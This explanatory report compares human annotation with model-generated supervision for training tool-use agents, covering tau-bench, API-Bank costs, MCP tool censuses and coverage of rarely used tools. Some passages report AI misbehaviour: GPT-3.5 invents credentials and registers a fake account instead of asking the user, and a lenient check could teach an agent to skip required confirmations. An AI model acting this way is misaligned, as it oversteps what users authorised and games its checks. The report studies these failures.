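# Human annotation and synthetic supervision for tool-use agents: cost, coverage and rarely used APIs

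## What a tool-use agent learns from, and who supplies it

A tool-use agent is a language model that can operate other software as well as write text. A language model by itself only produces text, and its knowledge ends with its training data. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, a survey by Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), describes how these limits hinder access to current information, exact computation, and reliable work with outside systems. The usual remedy is to give the model tools, which are outside functions it can call, such as a web search, a database query or a mouse click.

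At first, developers got models to use tools by putting instructions in the prompt. From about 2023 they increasingly trained models to use tools, because prompting was slow and expensive and often failed on long tasks. People can write, demonstrate, correct or grade the training material (human annotation), or a model or program can produce it (synthetic supervision).

### One request, from start to finish

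*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a small simulated shop. The paper's full records of how a GPT-4o agent dealt with customers include one about a keyboard.

Before the conversation starts, the agent receives the shop's policy and a description of each tool. For the tool that exchanges items from a delivered order, the description gives a name, a few lines on what the tool does (with a warning that an order allows only one return or exchange), and the parameters that a call must fill in. Such names and parameters make up an API, the published interface through which a program calls a piece of software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to software, uses much the same layout. In its *Architecture overview*, each tool has a unique name, a description and a schema for its inputs. A program that offers tools to agents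 in this way is called an MCP server.

A customer, Yusuf Rossi, writes that he wants to make a couple of exchanges. The agent finds his account by name and zip code, fetches the order, and fetches the shop's list of keyboards. He would like clicky switches and a coloured backlight, but the shop has no full-size model with both in stock, so he settles for one with no backlight. He confirms, and the agent writes this call:

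```
exchange_delivered_order_items(
    order_id = "#W2378156",
    item_ids = ["1151293680"],        # the keyboard he has
    new_item_ids = ["7706410293"],    # the keyboard he wants
    payment_method_id = "credit_card_9513926"
)
```

The model only writes the call. A program around the model runs it and adds the result to the conversation. Here the result is the updated order record, with a new status ("exchange requested") and a price difference of −3.17. The agent replies that the exchange has gone through and that $3.17 will go back to his card. The full record of the attempt, including the request, every call, every result and the final answer, is called a trajectory.

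Rossi then asks to swap his thermostat as well. The agent calls the same tool, gets an error because the order no longer counts as delivered, and passes him to a human colleague. The attempt has failed. The policy and the tool description both included the one-exchange rule, so the agent should have put both items into a single call. A grader who stopped reading after the keyboard exchange would have passed the agent, because its call was well formed and its reply was true. Yao and colleagues instead use a program that compares the shop's final database with the correct final database.

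### The four parts of supervision

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, put the set-up in symbols. The environment *E* consists of the tools, the data behind them and the rules. A task is a user's request *x* plus a starting state *s₀* of the environment. At each step the agent takes an action *a* (a tool call or a message) and gets back an observation *o*. The trajectory is then

τ = (x, s₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T, s_T)

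and a reward *R*(τ, x, E) records whether the outcome satisfied the request. That makes four things for someone to supply: the environment, the task, the trajectory and the check on success. Different hands can make each of them.

An agent's environment includes data as well as tools. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Tool Decathlon*, note that a tool for reading mail does not come with a realistic inbox, and that creating one in Gmail would take hundreds of registered accounts. They instead ran open-source mail, shop and course-management software on their own machines and filled it with data themselves. Yao and colleagues designed their shop's tools and rules by hand, but GPT-4 wrote most of the code that generated its customers and orders. For a simulated phone company, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, had a model draft the tools, the database and the tests, then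 corrected the code until the tests passed. *ASTRA* (Beike Language and Intelligence, 2026) builds its environments without human work. A model writes each tool as a short Python program from a question and its known answer, and the pipeline keeps the program only if running it returns that answer.

The source of the tasks varies just as much. Li and colleagues, a group of researchers and senior undergraduates, found or wrote 108 tasks themselves and spent several weeks checking and refining them. Barres and colleagues used a program to create 2,285 tasks by combining small phone faults from 15 groups. Each fault comes with functions that cause it (such as by switching on airplane mode), fix it, and test whether the phone now works. The program can confirm that each task stays unsolved until every fix has run. In *ASTRA*, a model reads the tool descriptions and writes requests to suit them.

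A trajectory can be a recording of a person at work. Hu and colleagues cite WebCPM, whose makers trained a model on records of people browsing the web. More often now a stronger model, the teacher, produces the trajectories and a weaker one, the student, trains on them. A model can even teach itself. Toolformer, a 2023 system, inserted candidate tool calls into ordinary text and kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict. For a context *c*, a tool result *r* and a later word *xᵢ*, Hu and colleagues write the gain as

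Δℓ = −log p(xᵢ | c) + log p(xᵢ | c, r)

which is positive when the result helped. No person marks anything as right or wrong, so this test supplies the check as well.

The check, or verifier, combines human and model work most closely. Li and colleagues wrote a separate checking script for every task. In *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote tasks and listed the facts that a correct answer must contain, and a model judges the answer against each fact. Experts can also write rubrics, which are lists of separate grading criteria. In *ASTRA*, a model grades example trajectories on seven scales and the pipeline averages the scores.

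Few data sets are therefore entirely human or entirely synthetic. Yao and colleagues wrote their tasks by hand, but they used a model to play the customer and ran a GPT-4 agent on each shop task more than 40 times to find instructions that could lead to two different outcomes. Even *ASTRA*, which is about as automated as such work gets, starts from 19,036 descriptions of existing tools, most of which people presumably built.

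### Learning by imitation and learning by practice

Which of the four parts a developer needs depends on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the steps in example trajectories. It adjusts the model so that each step in the example becomes more probable given everything before it, by reducing the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(aₜ | x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

The sum covers only the agent's own steps, because the student should learn to query a database rather than guess its contents. In *HyperTool* (2026), for instance, the loss applies to the model's reasoning and code but not to the tools' output.

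Fine-tuning thus needs trajectories, which already contain the task and the tool descriptions. It does not need a running environment, although whoever made the trajectories needed one or a passable imitation. It does not strictly need a check either, but it uses the same calculation for bad examples as for good ones, so the keyboard conversation would train a student to exchange items one at a time. This is why people put effort into filtering trajectories. Wang and colleagues also object that the student copies what another model did and gets no practice in the situations that its own mistakes lead to.

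Reinforcement learning supplies that practice. The model makes its own attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the steps of the better attempts more probable. Nobody has to provide example trajectories, but the tasks, a working environment and a check all become necessary. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model tries the same task several times, and each attempt's score *rᵢ* counts relative to its group:

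Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

If every attempt at a task succeeds or every attempt fails, the scores are all equal and the task contributes nothing to training. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, identify such prompts as one of two main sources of wasted computation. The problem also affects who should write the tasks, because a fixed set gets easier as the model improves. Wang and colleagues address this by having a model read the student's recent failures and write new tasks aimed at them. Human writers would struggle to do this in the middle of a training run.

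Wang and colleagues' main reward is all or nothing. The agent earns it only if the database is correct and the agent has told the user what they needed to know. *ASTRA* gives partial credit. If an agent solves *n̂* of a task's *n* parts in *c* tool calls, its reward is the harmonic mean of *n̂/n* and *n̂/c* (leaving aside a small constant that prevents division by zero). An agent that solves three parts out of four in six calls gets 0.75 for completeness, 0.5 for efficiency and 0.6 overall.

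A cheaper design needs no environment. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) uses a fragment of a trajectory, the reference call, as the answer key. It compares the model's call with this reference and gives 0.2 of the score for valid format, 0.3 for the right tool and 0.5 for the right arguments.

No check catches every error. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could return an item without asking the customer to confirm, against the shop's policy, and still get full marks. This makes a test score slightly inaccurate, but if the same check is used in training, the model may learn to skip the confirmation.

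Many developers use fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in sequence. *ASTRA* argues that fine-tuning should come first, because reinforcement learning alone is limited by the starting model's abilities, and that reinforcement learning should follow, because fine-tuning alone gives the model no feedback from an environment.

### Coverage, and the long tail

A data set's "coverage" can mean the range of tools, combinations of tools or domains of work it includes, and a set can be wide in one sense and narrow in another.

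Individual tools are the easiest to count. *ASTRA* covers a wide range, with 19,036 tool descriptions from 1,585 servers. To combine tools, a model proposes plausible sequences, the pipeline joins them into a graph with an arrow from each tool to the tools that followed it, and random walks along the arrows produce new sequences. But every sequence stays within one server, so the example trajectories never move a figure from a database server to a mail server, for example. *MCP-Atlas* has only 220 tools on 36 servers, but 98.6% of its tasks need at least two servers.

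The number of possible tool combinations grows much faster than the number of tools. With 220 tools there are 48,180 ordered pairs, and with 19,036 there are more than 362 million. Most of these pairs don't form a sensible task, but there are surely still more sensible pairs than anyone could demonstrate by hand.

Domains of work (retail, finance, telecoms) are harder to count because nobody has settled how large a domain is. Beike's group counts 41 in its collection, while Bandi and colleagues sort their servers into five categories, so the two figures are hardly comparable. Domains still matter because rules and background knowledge change from one to the next. The shop's one-exchange rule, for example, doesn't help an agent rebook a flight. Barres and colleagues' 2,285 phone-support tasks cover many combinations but all belong to a single domain.

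Tool use is also uneven. A few tools, such as search and mail, come up constantly, while a long tail of other tools each get little use. The tail is large, as Li and colleagues describe MCP as a way to connect agents to tens of thousands of applications. Demonstrating an obscure tool takes a human annotator at least as much effort as demonstrating a popular one, and the demonstration helps with far fewer requests. A budget for human annotation would therefore probably run out before it covered much of the tail. A model can write examples for the ten-thousandth tool at about the same cost as for the first, provided that the tool has a usable description, but there may be nobody available who knows the tool well enough to notice a mistake.

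A data set with many tools may still miss the rarely used ones. Beike's group dropped tools with vague descriptions and servers with fewer than three tools. Li and colleagues began from applications they considered valuable and common. Both choices are sensible, but both probably exclude rare tools more often than popular ones.

### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method that developers use to compare agents. Liu and colleagues warn that scores on tool-calling benchmarks can shift substantially with the random seed, the system prompt and the way earlier turns are put back into the conversation, so a small gap between two papers' figures may not reflect a real difference between their agents. Some results also use Yao and colleagues' pass^k, which measures consistency as the chance that *all* of *k* attempts at a task succeed. An agent that succeeds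 in three of four attempts has a pass^1 of 75% and an estimated pass^2 of 50%.

- BFCL: Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, test whether a model writes correct function calls, by comparing the structure of the code, and whether it can hold back when no call fits; version 4, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* page, tests web search, memory and sensitivity to format.
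- τ-bench: 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, each a conversation with a simulated user under a written policy.
- τ²-bench: the same approach plus phone support, where the simulated user has tools too and the agent must talk the user through the repair.
- Toolathlon (the Tool Decathlon): Li and colleagues' 108 long tasks across 32 applications and 604 tools.
- MCP-Atlas: 1,000 expert-written requests that never name a tool, with irrelevant tools mixed in among the useful ones.
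- WebVoyager: *WebVoyager* (2024) introduced both a browser agent and a set of tasks on 15 popular websites, with a model that reads text and images as the judge.
- Online-Mind2Web: another set of tasks for browser agents on live websites.

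## API-Bank's tool dialogues, written by people and by a model

*API-Bank* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2023) is an early project that reported the cost of both human annotation and synthetic supervision. The researchers paid people $8 for each conversation between a user and a tool-using assistant, and had ChatGPT generate more for $0.10 each. They kept the human conversations for testing and trained a model, Lynx, on the generated ones. The models they tested are now obsolete, so the scores are less useful today than the prices and the ways each method went wrong.

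### Tools and dialogues made by hand

Li and colleagues first spent 98 person-days building 73 tools as working programs, including alarms, hotel booking, bank balances and a symptom checker. Many of the tools read or change a small database. Each has its own test of whether a call is right, because the standard varies. A call to the alarm tool must give exactly the right time, while a search for a tool may use any keywords that find it.

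Tools that use personal data require a token. To get one, the assistant must ask the user for their name and password and pass them to a separate tool. Even adding a reminder about a sales report therefore means asking the user a question and then making two tool calls in the right order.

The dialogues have three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the assistant gets descriptions of the tools it needs. At the middle level, it gets only a search tool and has to use it to find the others. At the hardest level, it must also work out a series of calls from a single request.

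Two annotators wrote each dialogue and two more checked it. They earned $15 an hour, so the $8 cost of a dialogue covers about 32 minutes of work, shared among four people. Of the 400 dialogues, 21.5% were discarded, leaving 314 with 753 calls.

Some of the dialogues described as written by people, and priced at $8, may have begun as ChatGPT drafts. In the first description of the benchmark, from April 2023, ChatGPT drafted the dialogues from tool descriptions, people checked every draft, and roughly half failed. The benchmark has grown since then, but some of those early dialogues may remain, because its easiest level still has 399 test items, the same as the number of calls at that level in April 2023.

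Li and colleagues also found that the annotators could think of only about 100 APIs. Higher pay would not have raised that number much. Of the 73 finished tools, 22 look up or process information and 19 manage a schedule, which suggests that people think of these uses first. Anybody listing useful software from memory would probably name calendars early and might never name a tool that estimates the cost of dental work.

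This is a limit on inventing tools, though, and is weak evidence of how many tools people could demonstrate. Annotators given a catalogue of real APIs would take much longer to run out of tools, but each dialogue would still cost $8.

### Five agents in a row

Li and colleagues divided the work of generating the training data among five agents. All five are ChatGPT with different prompts, and each passes its output to the next.

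1. The domain agent proposes areas of life or work. Its ideas include nutrition planning, mental health hotlines and, indeed, estimates of dental costs.
2. The API agent invents tools for a domain. Its prompt contains examples from Public APIs, a list of real services, to keep the inventions realistic.
3. The request agent picks one or more of the invented tools and one of the three levels of difficulty, then writes a user's request that fits both.
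4. The dialogue agent plays the assistant and the software. It writes the calls, makes up what the tools return, and replies to the user.
5. The tester agent compares the finished dialogue with the project's design rules and accepts or rejects it.

The pipeline produced 1,888 dialogues from 2,138 APIs in 1,000 domains. These dialogues cover a much wider range than the hand-built set, but there are fewer dialogues than APIs, so a typical API can appear in very few dialogues.

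The tester agent rejected 35% of what it read. People who looked at the rejected dialogues agreed with 78% of the decisions. In a sample of 100 accepted dialogues, they judged 94% usable. (With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 88% to 97%.)

Li and colleagues had also tried putting all the instructions into one prompt. ChatGPT then produced usable dialogues only 5% of the time, and GPT-4 managed 25%. The comparison with 94% slightly flatters the five agents, because their figure comes after filtering. It is possible to estimate how they would have done without the tester, by adding the good dialogues that it accepted to the good ones that it wrongly threw away:

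0.65 × 0.94 + 0.35 × 0.22 ≈ 0.69

This implies that about 69% of the unfiltered dialogues were usable. Splitting the job into small steps accounted for most of the improvement, even with a weaker model than GPT-4. The tester raised the usable share by another 25 percentage points but also discarded some good examples.

### What Lynx learned

Lynx began as Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that could follow instructions but had no particular training in tool use. Alpaca made 15.19% of the benchmark's calls correctly. After fine-tuning on the generated dialogues, Lynx made 39.58% correctly, compared with 47.16% for GPT-3.5 and 60.24% for GPT-4. Lynx therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between Alpaca and its teacher, ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. The training dialogues cost between $190 and $290, depending on whether the $0.10 per dialogue already covers the rejected ones.

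Lynx's main error was to call the wrong API or one that did not exist. By contrast, 163 of GPT-3.5's 261 errors at the two easier levels in the April 2023 tests came from making no call at all. Lynx had apparently learned to call an API but was much less reliable at choosing the right one. The training data may have contributed to this. The dialogue agent invented a result for each call it wrote, so the data probably contained few examples of a call failing because the API did not exist.

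The test was also fairly lenient. At the two easier levels, the model receives a correct conversation up to some point and writes only the next call, so an early mistake cannot affect later calls.

Newer models have surpassed these scores. *RubricRefine* (2026) reports API-Bank scores between 68% and 74% for four later OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and even those four are now well behind the best models. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.48% for Qwen2.5-7B, a model of Lynx's size, without extra tool-use training, and 72.19% after reinforcement learning.

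The scoring has changed since 2023, so none of these figures is strictly comparable with Lynx's. Exact matching also marks some good calls wrong. In *SMOPD*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) had a second model reread the calls that exact matching had marked wrong. Under this more lenient standard, a 1.5-billion-parameter model they had trained on tool calls reached 87.1%.

Fine-tuning can now make a model worse at calling tools. In the *MATCH* comparison, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.48% without fine-tuning, 50.59% after fine-tuning on 400 examples of tool calls, and 47.07% after fine-tuning on 4,000. The 1.5-billion-parameter version, which started at 30.65%, did improve. Lynx's large gain is therefore probably due in good part to Alpaca's weakness at calling tools before fine-tuning, and the same recipe might not help a model that already calls them competently.

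### Whether the saving is really 98%

Li and colleagues put the saving from generated data at 98%. The two collections differ in more than price, however.

| | Human dialogues | Generated dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Testing | Training |
| Dialogues kept | 314 | 1,888 |
| Tools | 73 working programs | 2,138 invented descriptions |
| Domains | 8 | 1,000 |
| Tool results | Real output | Made up by ChatGPT |
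| Discarded | 21.5% | 35% |
| Price per dialogue | $8 | $0.10 |

The saving is still 98% if both prices apply to every dialogue, including the discarded ones. A human dialogue that passes checking then costs $8 / 0.785, or $10.19, and a usable generated one costs $0.10 / (0.65 × 0.94), or about $0.16.

But the human price leaves out the tools. If the 98 person-days had cost only the annotators' $15 an hour, for eight hours a day, the bill would come to $11,760, or $37 for each of the 314 dialogues. Programmers usually cost more than that. The generated dialogues avoid this bill because no tool ever runs. A project that wanted ChatGPT's dialogues to run on working tools would have to pay it, and its saving on 314 dialogues would fall to about 21%. On 1,888 dialogues the saving would be about 61%, because the same tools serve more of them. (*ASTRA*'s approach, where a model writes the tools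 as well, attacks this part of the cost.)

Working tools are worth the expense because they expose mistakes. In one of the April 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 needed a token to add an entry to a user's agenda. Instead of asking the user for a password, it made up a username and password. The login failed because the account didn't exist. GPT-3.5 then searched for a tool that registers accounts, registered the made-up user and put the entry in that user's agenda. With simulated tools, the same agent writes the call and the result, so the made-up password could easily have worked the first time, and a student model trained on that dialogue would learn to invent passwords.

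Running the tools doesn't catch every mistake. In an example in the API-Bank appendix, a user asks for a financial analyst's monthly salary after tax. The assistant finds a salary tool and a tax tool, calls both, and gets back $70,000. It reports this as the monthly figure, although it is surely the yearly salary. The software raised no error because every call was valid.

The larger gap in the case for a 98% saving is that Li and colleagues never trained a model on human dialogues. They established the cost of each kind of dialogue, but the model-written ones save money only if each teaches about as much as a human-written one, or if enough of them can make up the difference and still cost less.

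*API-BLEND* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024), from IBM, comes closest to the missing experiment. It converted five older datasets, in which people had labelled requests to voice assistants, flight-information systems and the like, into about 159,000 examples of API calls. It used fixed rules to convert three of the datasets and a language model to rewrite the requests for the other two. The human labelling was already paid for, so this is a cheap way to get human annotation where suitable datasets exist.

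They trained LLaMA-2-7B on the result and compared it with Lynx, using a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and unnecessary APIs. Their model scored 0.52 on API-Bank's easiest level and 0.38 on the middle level, while Lynx scored 0.31 and 0.19. Both models were poor at filling in parameters, with neither scoring above 0.16.

This seems to favor human data, even on Lynx's own benchmark, but too much else differed to credit the data alone. The IBM model had a newer base and far more examples, and the prompts followed IBM's format, which Lynx had not trained on. The result also changes with the test. On three sets of requests from ToolLLM, the project behind ToolBench, Lynx scored between 0.33 and 0.50 and the IBM model between 0.07 and 0.19. Similarity to each model's training data does not seem to explain the difference between tests, because ChatGPT wrote the ToolLLM requests,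 but the IBM model led by 0.46 to 0.32 on ToolAlpaca, which was also written by a model. Averaged over all the test sets, the two were close, with the IBM model at 0.41 and Lynx at 0.37.

A fair test would start from one base model and spend the same money on human and generated dialogues. At API-Bank's prices, the cost of all 1,888 generated dialogues would buy two or three dozen human ones. The smaller human set would not necessarily do worse, because more examples do not reliably produce a better model. Liu and colleagues report in *MATCH* that training on 400 examples raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on API-Bank from 40.54% to 52.76%, while training on 4,000 raised it only to 43.89%.

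## How many tools exist and how unevenly they are used

API-Bank's annotators ran out of ideas at about 100 APIs. By early 2026, developers had published far more. Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a census for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, counted 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers. By comparison, *ASTRA* uses 1,585 servers, and Toucan, a generated data set from 2025, uses 495.

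### Counting the tools

Stein searched GitHub, where programmers publish code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a user's bookmark). Adding the servers listed in the Smithery directory brought the total to 73,338 candidates. Stein then used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to read the documentation, reject anything that was not an MCP server, and list each server's tools. The count leaves out companies' private tools and any server whose documentation doesn't describe its tools, so the true total is higher.

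The same model also matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. The 18,796 tasks would not all fit in one prompt, so the model chose one of 12 broad domains, then a cluster of tasks within it, then a single task. Eight people with graduate degrees in machine learning sorted samples of tools into the 12 domains without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with it 74% of the time. Stein considers the finer levels less reliable and mostly reports the broad domains.

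The total grew from 4,888 tools in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026, doubling about every two and a half months. Coding agents contributed to this growth. The share of new servers with visible traces of AI assistance rose from 6% to 62% over the same period. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a short summary of the census, suggests that the supply of human developers no longer limits the supply of tools.

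In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) found 1,328,233 tools in October 2026, seven times the earlier count. They collected servers from 17 directories and extracted the tools from source code instead of documentation, so the difference reflects a wider search as well as growth.

### A few servers get most of the downloads

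Stein used downloads to estimate how popular the servers are. Software and IT tools dominate both the supply and the downloads:

| Domain | Share of tools | Share of server downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | 67% | 90% |
| Business, finance and customer service | 18% | 5% |
| Scientific research and technical analysis | 5% | 3% |
| Art and culture | 3% | under 1% |
| Education, HR and training | 1% | under 1% |
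| Everything else, including healthcare and logistics | 5% | 1% |

Downloads are even more uneven between servers. On NPM, the main download service for JavaScript packages, 13 servers account for 79.3% of MCP downloads. On PyPI, the equivalent for Python, the top 13 account for 42.9%. Official servers (those published by registered companies such as PayPal and GitHub) offer only 8,469 tools, under 5% of the total, but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads.

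These download figures are only a rough guide to use. A download means that a person or an automated script installed a server, but an agent may then call the server's tools thousands of times or never. Servers that run remotely need no download, and only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers had any download data. Stein also had to divide each server's downloads evenly among its tools, which hides differences between popular and rarely used tools on the same server. In Smithery's data, which count uses, the software share is about 80%, so the 90% figure probably overstates software's share of agents' work.

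Tang and colleagues argue that MCP has expanded beyond software, because they place 85% of tools in other domains. Much of their disagreement with Stein comes from how they define those domains. They use 18, with separate ones for infrastructure, data, security, AI and the web, and many of the tools in these would count as software and IT in Stein's scheme.

Tang and colleagues' finer sorting is more useful for understanding what is in the long tail. They grouped tools that do the same job, such as 18 tools for sending an email through Gmail, into 58,915 distinct capabilities. About 74% of the tools they sorted have at least 20 alternatives, so a tool that hardly anyone downloads is often just another way of doing something common. But nearly a quarter of the capabilities (about 14,600), such as managing a pronunciation dictionary, have only one tool each.

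### The price of labelling every tool by hand

API-Bank's cost of $8 per dialogue is a starting point for estimating the cost of covering all this with human annotation. The table's estimates use ten dialogues per item, which is a guess at how many a model would need.

| What the dialogues cover | Number of items | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tools on official servers, February 2026 | 8,469 | $0.7 million |
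| All tools in the February 2026 census | 177,436 | $14.2 million |
| Distinct capabilities, October 2026 | 58,915 | $4.7 million |
| All tools in the October 2026 count | 1,328,233 | $106 million |

A large AI laboratory could pay the $14.2 million needed to cover all the tools, and might consider $106 million, but it would get much better value from covering the popular ones. The official servers' tools are 5% of the total but account for 58% of downloads, and covering them would cost $0.7 million. Covering the rest, which account for 42% of downloads, would cost $13.5 million.

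Human annotation cannot cover every combination of tools. The 177,436 tools form about 15.7 billion pairs, even ignoring the order of the calls (177,436 × 177,435 / 2). One dialogue for each pair would cost $126 billion and take more than four million people working full-time for a year. Even if only one pair in a thousand were worth a dialogue, the dialogues would still cost $126 million, and many tasks need three or more tools.

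The tools also keep changing. Tang and colleagues found that developers had updated 39% of the code repositories in one group within the previous 90 days, and 47% of those with a capability that no other tool offers. Many updates leave names and parameters unchanged, but some change them, and a model trained on old dialogues then learns calls that fail. Stein's figures also imply an average of about 13,000 new tools a month. At API-Bank's 32 minutes of work per dialogue, writing ten dialogues for each new tool would take roughly 440 people working full time.

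The $8 price also depends on annotators at $15 an hour being able to do the job. Tang and colleagues' groups include tools for profiling chromatin accessibility (finding the parts of a cell's DNA that are open to other molecules). A person who doesn't know genomics could probably write a valid call to such a tool but couldn't tell whether the call made sense. Professional work also takes longer. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduces GDPWorks, a set of 83 professional tasks made by the data company Snorkel AI, with a median estimate of four hours of expert time per task. At four hours per demonstration and $50 an hour, ten demonstrations for every tool in Stein's census would cost about $355 million. For the most obscure tools, the only people with the right knowledge may be the developer and a handful of users, whom an annotation company is unlikely to employ.

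### Whether rarely used tools need labels at all

These calculations apply only if a model needs examples of each tool, and it may not. A good programmer can use unfamiliar software after reading its documentation. If models can do the same with tool descriptions, most of the rarely used tools need no dialogues.

Recent benchmark scores seem to favour this view. In MCP-Atlas, the model gets 10 to 25 tools for each task and must work out which to use. On the leaderboard kept by Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, GPT-5.1 passed 50.1% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 passed 69.8%, while the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.1 passed 87.2% and 88.1%. These scores are good evidence that models can choose between tools and combine them. They are weak evidence about obscure tools, because the benchmark's servers include GitHub, Slack, Notion and Google Maps, which are far from the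 long tail, and the models may well have been trained on these or very similar tools.

In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 6,050 examples with 12 tools that look up places, phone numbers and ticket prices, and then changed the tools. In one test, the tool for adult ticket prices kept its name, but its new description ruled out that use, and a new tool with a different name did the job instead. The fine-tuned model's accuracy on this test was 50.4 percentage points lower than with unchanged tools. It had evidently learned to choose the tool by its name and disregard the description.

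Qwen had lost only 29.8 points before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning made it worse at reading descriptions. Accuracy also fell sharply when Lv and colleagues replaced the tools' names with random ones but left the descriptions unchanged. A version trained by reinforcement learning held up better on both tests, but it also failed when the tools had to run in reverse order.

The remedy needed little human work. Lv and colleagues automatically altered 30% of the fine-tuning examples by rewording tool names and descriptions, inserting errors for the model to recover from, and adding cases where the right response was to give up. The drop on the ticket-price test shrank from 50.4 points to 4.1. Some of the alterations closely resemble the tests, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is, and a 7-billion-parameter model with 12 tools is very different from the models on Scale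 AI's leaderboard. Even so, the experiment suggests that varied examples matter more for training a student model than examples of every tool.

Practice at exploring tools may also help. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) describes ToolMaster, a model trained to try tools before relying on them. It improved most on problems with tools unlike those in its training data. A comparison model trained only on correct trajectories tended to pick tools that looked familiar.

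The argument also depends on the descriptions being good enough to learn from. Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, tested three open models in a simulated workplace with 42 tools, where the agent writes short programs that call the tools. In one version, each description included a handwritten note on what the tool returns, such as the names of the fields. With the notes, the share of tasks completed rose from 16.0% to 55.5% for Nemotron-3-Nano and from 66.4% to 89.1% for Gemma-4-26B. Qwen3.8-27B, the strongest of the three, improved only from 97.5% to 99.2%.

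Sample calls can do a similar job. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that adding examples to tool definitions raised accuracy on complicated parameters from 72% to 90% in internal tests. The company recommends one to five examples per tool to clarify details such as whether a date should be written "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024". Writing these examples is a form of human annotation, but it is much cheaper than producing ten dialogues. The tool's own developer can also do it, which avoids the shortage of annotators who know the tool, as long as the developer takes the time.

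### Too many tools to choose from

A model that can use any tool from its description still has to find the right one. *HumanMCP* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini picked the right tool 98.2% of the time from a list of 10, but 88.2% from a list of 100. GPT-4o-mini is small and rather old, but the problem also affects newer models. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its *tool search* feature that accuracy declines once an agent has more than 30 to 50 tools loaded.

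Tang and colleagues added random, irrelevant tools to 100 MCP-Atlas tasks that already had about 15 tools each. GPT-5.6-Luna's pass rate rose from 61% to 64% with 30 extra tools, then fell to 54% with 50. With only 100 tasks, differences of this size could partly be chance. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy on desktop tasks fell sharply as the number of available tools grew. However, the tasks with more tools were also harder, since accuracy fell on them even when the agent could use only the mouse and keyboard.

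An agent can avoid much of the problem by starting with a search tool, as in API-Bank's middle level, and loading only the few descriptions that look relevant. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, this raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Even without search, the newer model handled the long list much better. But search matches the wording of names and descriptions, so an agent may never find a poorly described niche tool, even if it could have used it well.

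Some tasks may not need a niche tool. General-purpose servers, such as those that let an agent operate a web browser or run any code, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads in Stein's census. An agent with a browser can fill in a form on a website that has no MCP server, but filling it in correctly still requires knowledge that depends more on the occupation than on the tool.

### Which occupations the data covers

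Published tools match a small part of the work that people do. Stein found at least one tool for 2,060 of O\*NET's 18,796 tasks, and ten or more for 766. These task counts are approximate because they rely on the finest level of the classification. Computer and mathematical occupations have 116,053 tools, compared with 294 for legal occupations. Many of the tasks without a tool are physical, so software would not help much with them.

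Benchmark coverage is just as uneven. Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data to AI developers, used a model to match the tasks in 29 benchmarks to O\*NET. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts an O\*NET task as covered if at least five benchmark prompts involve it. The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, and 208 of 923 occupations have at least one covered task. Those 208 include 29 of the 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations and 9 of the 62 in education and library work. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

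Mercor has an interest in finding gaps that experts could fill, and several of its choices make the gaps look larger. It left out benchmarks that the best models have mastered, capped the number per job family, and started with only 29. The company acknowledges that an incomplete list lowers its estimates of coverage. But academic researchers reached a similar conclusion from a larger sample. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) maps 43 benchmarks and 72,342 tasks to 1,016 occupations and finds that agent development centres on programming, while most employment and economic value lie elsewhere. Mercor based its matching method on this work, so the two studies could share some errors.

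Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to training data, much of which developers keep private. Other public material covers more occupations. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) finds that agent skills (written instructions for a particular kind of task) shared on GitHub span nearly the full range of occupations. However, the people who write them are mostly technically skilled early adopters, so a programmer may well have written a skill meant for a court clerk. Data companies are also adding occupations, but slowly. GDPWorks covers 36 that were missing from GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, bringing the combined total to 80.

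In Mercor's map, the benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely touch those of legal secretaries and court clerks, though their work is similarly open to AI. These jobs use ordinary software such as mail, calendars and documents, for which tools and examples are plentiful. But an agent would lack the court's filing rules and the clerk's sense of which mistakes matter, and a tool description is unlikely to contain either.

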